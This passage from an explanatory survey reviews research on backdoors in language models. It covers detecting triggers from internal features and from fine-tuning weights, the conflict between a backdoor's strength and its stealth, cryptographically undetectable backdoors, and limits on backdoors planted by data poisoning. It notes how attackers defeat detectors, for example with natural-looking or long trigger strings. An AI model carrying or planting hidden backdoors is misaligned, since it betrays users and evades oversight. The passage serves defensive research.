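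Qin and colleagues instead searched for topics inside the model. They knew the exact reply that their backdoors produced and looked for internal features that made it more likely. This worked on all three of their simple backdoors. In one case, the person searching did not know the trigger and identified it as astrology combined with prophetic language.

The method failed in more realistic tests. One model had learned from false documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The researchers couldn't work back from its warnings about bananas to the topic that triggered them, peanuts. They found internal changes that produced the warning, but those changes had no recognisable connection to peanuts.

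#### Reading the trigger from the weights

A defender who has the original model can also search without running the suspicious one. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measured how strongly fine-tuning had changed the model's early processing of each token. Because ordinary fine-tuning also affects some tokens more than others, Khilar compared each measurement with those from several clean fine-tuned models:

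z = (change for this token − average change in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, the method gave its highest score to a token that was part of the trigger. One of the models had a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. However, an attacker who knew the method could reduce its success to zero without weakening the backdoor. Finding the trigger this way also doesn't show how to remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

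### Do strength and stealth conflict?

Hiding a backdoor sometimes weakens it or damages the model. Hughes and colleagues tried to hide backdoors by training models to behave internally like a clean model on ordinary inputs. For backdoors that removed refusals, this cut the average success rate from about 39% to 9%. Backdoors that changed the tone of responses still worked about 68% of the time in the models with up to 7 billion parameters, but the same training ruined the 8-billion-parameter model's general abilities.

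A stronger backdoor isn't always easier to detect, either. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) found that detectors did well on backdoors from moderately intensive training but struggled when the training was very intensive or very light. On one dataset, such training cut a detector's accuracy from 100% to 0%. A defence may succeed on a standard set of backdoors partly because of how the researchers trained them.

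Stealth also depends on how people look for the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues call the backdoor aimed at a famous person the stealthiest in their benchmark, because the prompt contains no inserted token that a search could find. It was also among the strongest. But a tester who asked the model about that person would probably notice the hostile answers. Testers might never guess a trigger that is a rare string, though an automatic scanner could recover it from the model's memory.

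An ordinary string that appears in very few prompts avoids much of this conflict, because it looks normal and testers seldom type it. In the experiment by Xinyan Hu and colleagues, such a string also worked better than the rare string. The experiment tested only one ordinary trigger, so ordinary strings may not be stronger in general, but a natural-looking trigger need not be weak.

### Provably undetectable backdoors

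Some backdoors are undetectable in a mathematical sense. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it tell any customer how to get an application approved by changing it slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount.

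They define two levels of secrecy:

- Black-box undetectability: someone who can only query the model cannot feasibly find a single input on which it differs from the clean one.
- White-box undetectability: someone who has the full model, including its weights, cannot feasibly tell whether it contains a backdoor.

For the black-box version, the company adds a check for a digital signature to the model, and only someone with the signing key can produce an input that passes. This works for any classifier. In the white-box version, the company uses the correct algorithm and data but tampers with the random numbers that start the training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this version only for two simple kinds of model. Both proofs assume that certain cryptographic problems are hard to solve.

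The attacker in these proofs controls the training or the finished model. Someone who supplies poisoned data can't add a signature check or choose the random numbers, so the guarantees don't apply to them. Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning probably wouldn't meet their definition of undetectable, because existing statistical methods can find its traces.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a more general reason. If an attacker successfully teaches a model a secret rule for recognising triggers, using only examples labelled as trigger or not, then the rule must be learnable from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too.

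Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this argument. When the rule was easy to learn, the attacker's models recognised triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When the rule was a hard cryptographic one, both stayed near 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples but couldn't recognise new triggers.

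The argument doesn't make backdoors easy to find, because the defender first needs examples of the trigger, and Kaneko treats getting them as a separate problem. An attacker can make that very hard without any cryptography by choosing a long enough string. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token sequences, so a tester who tries them one by one is unlikely to find the trigger unless part of it also activates the backdoor.
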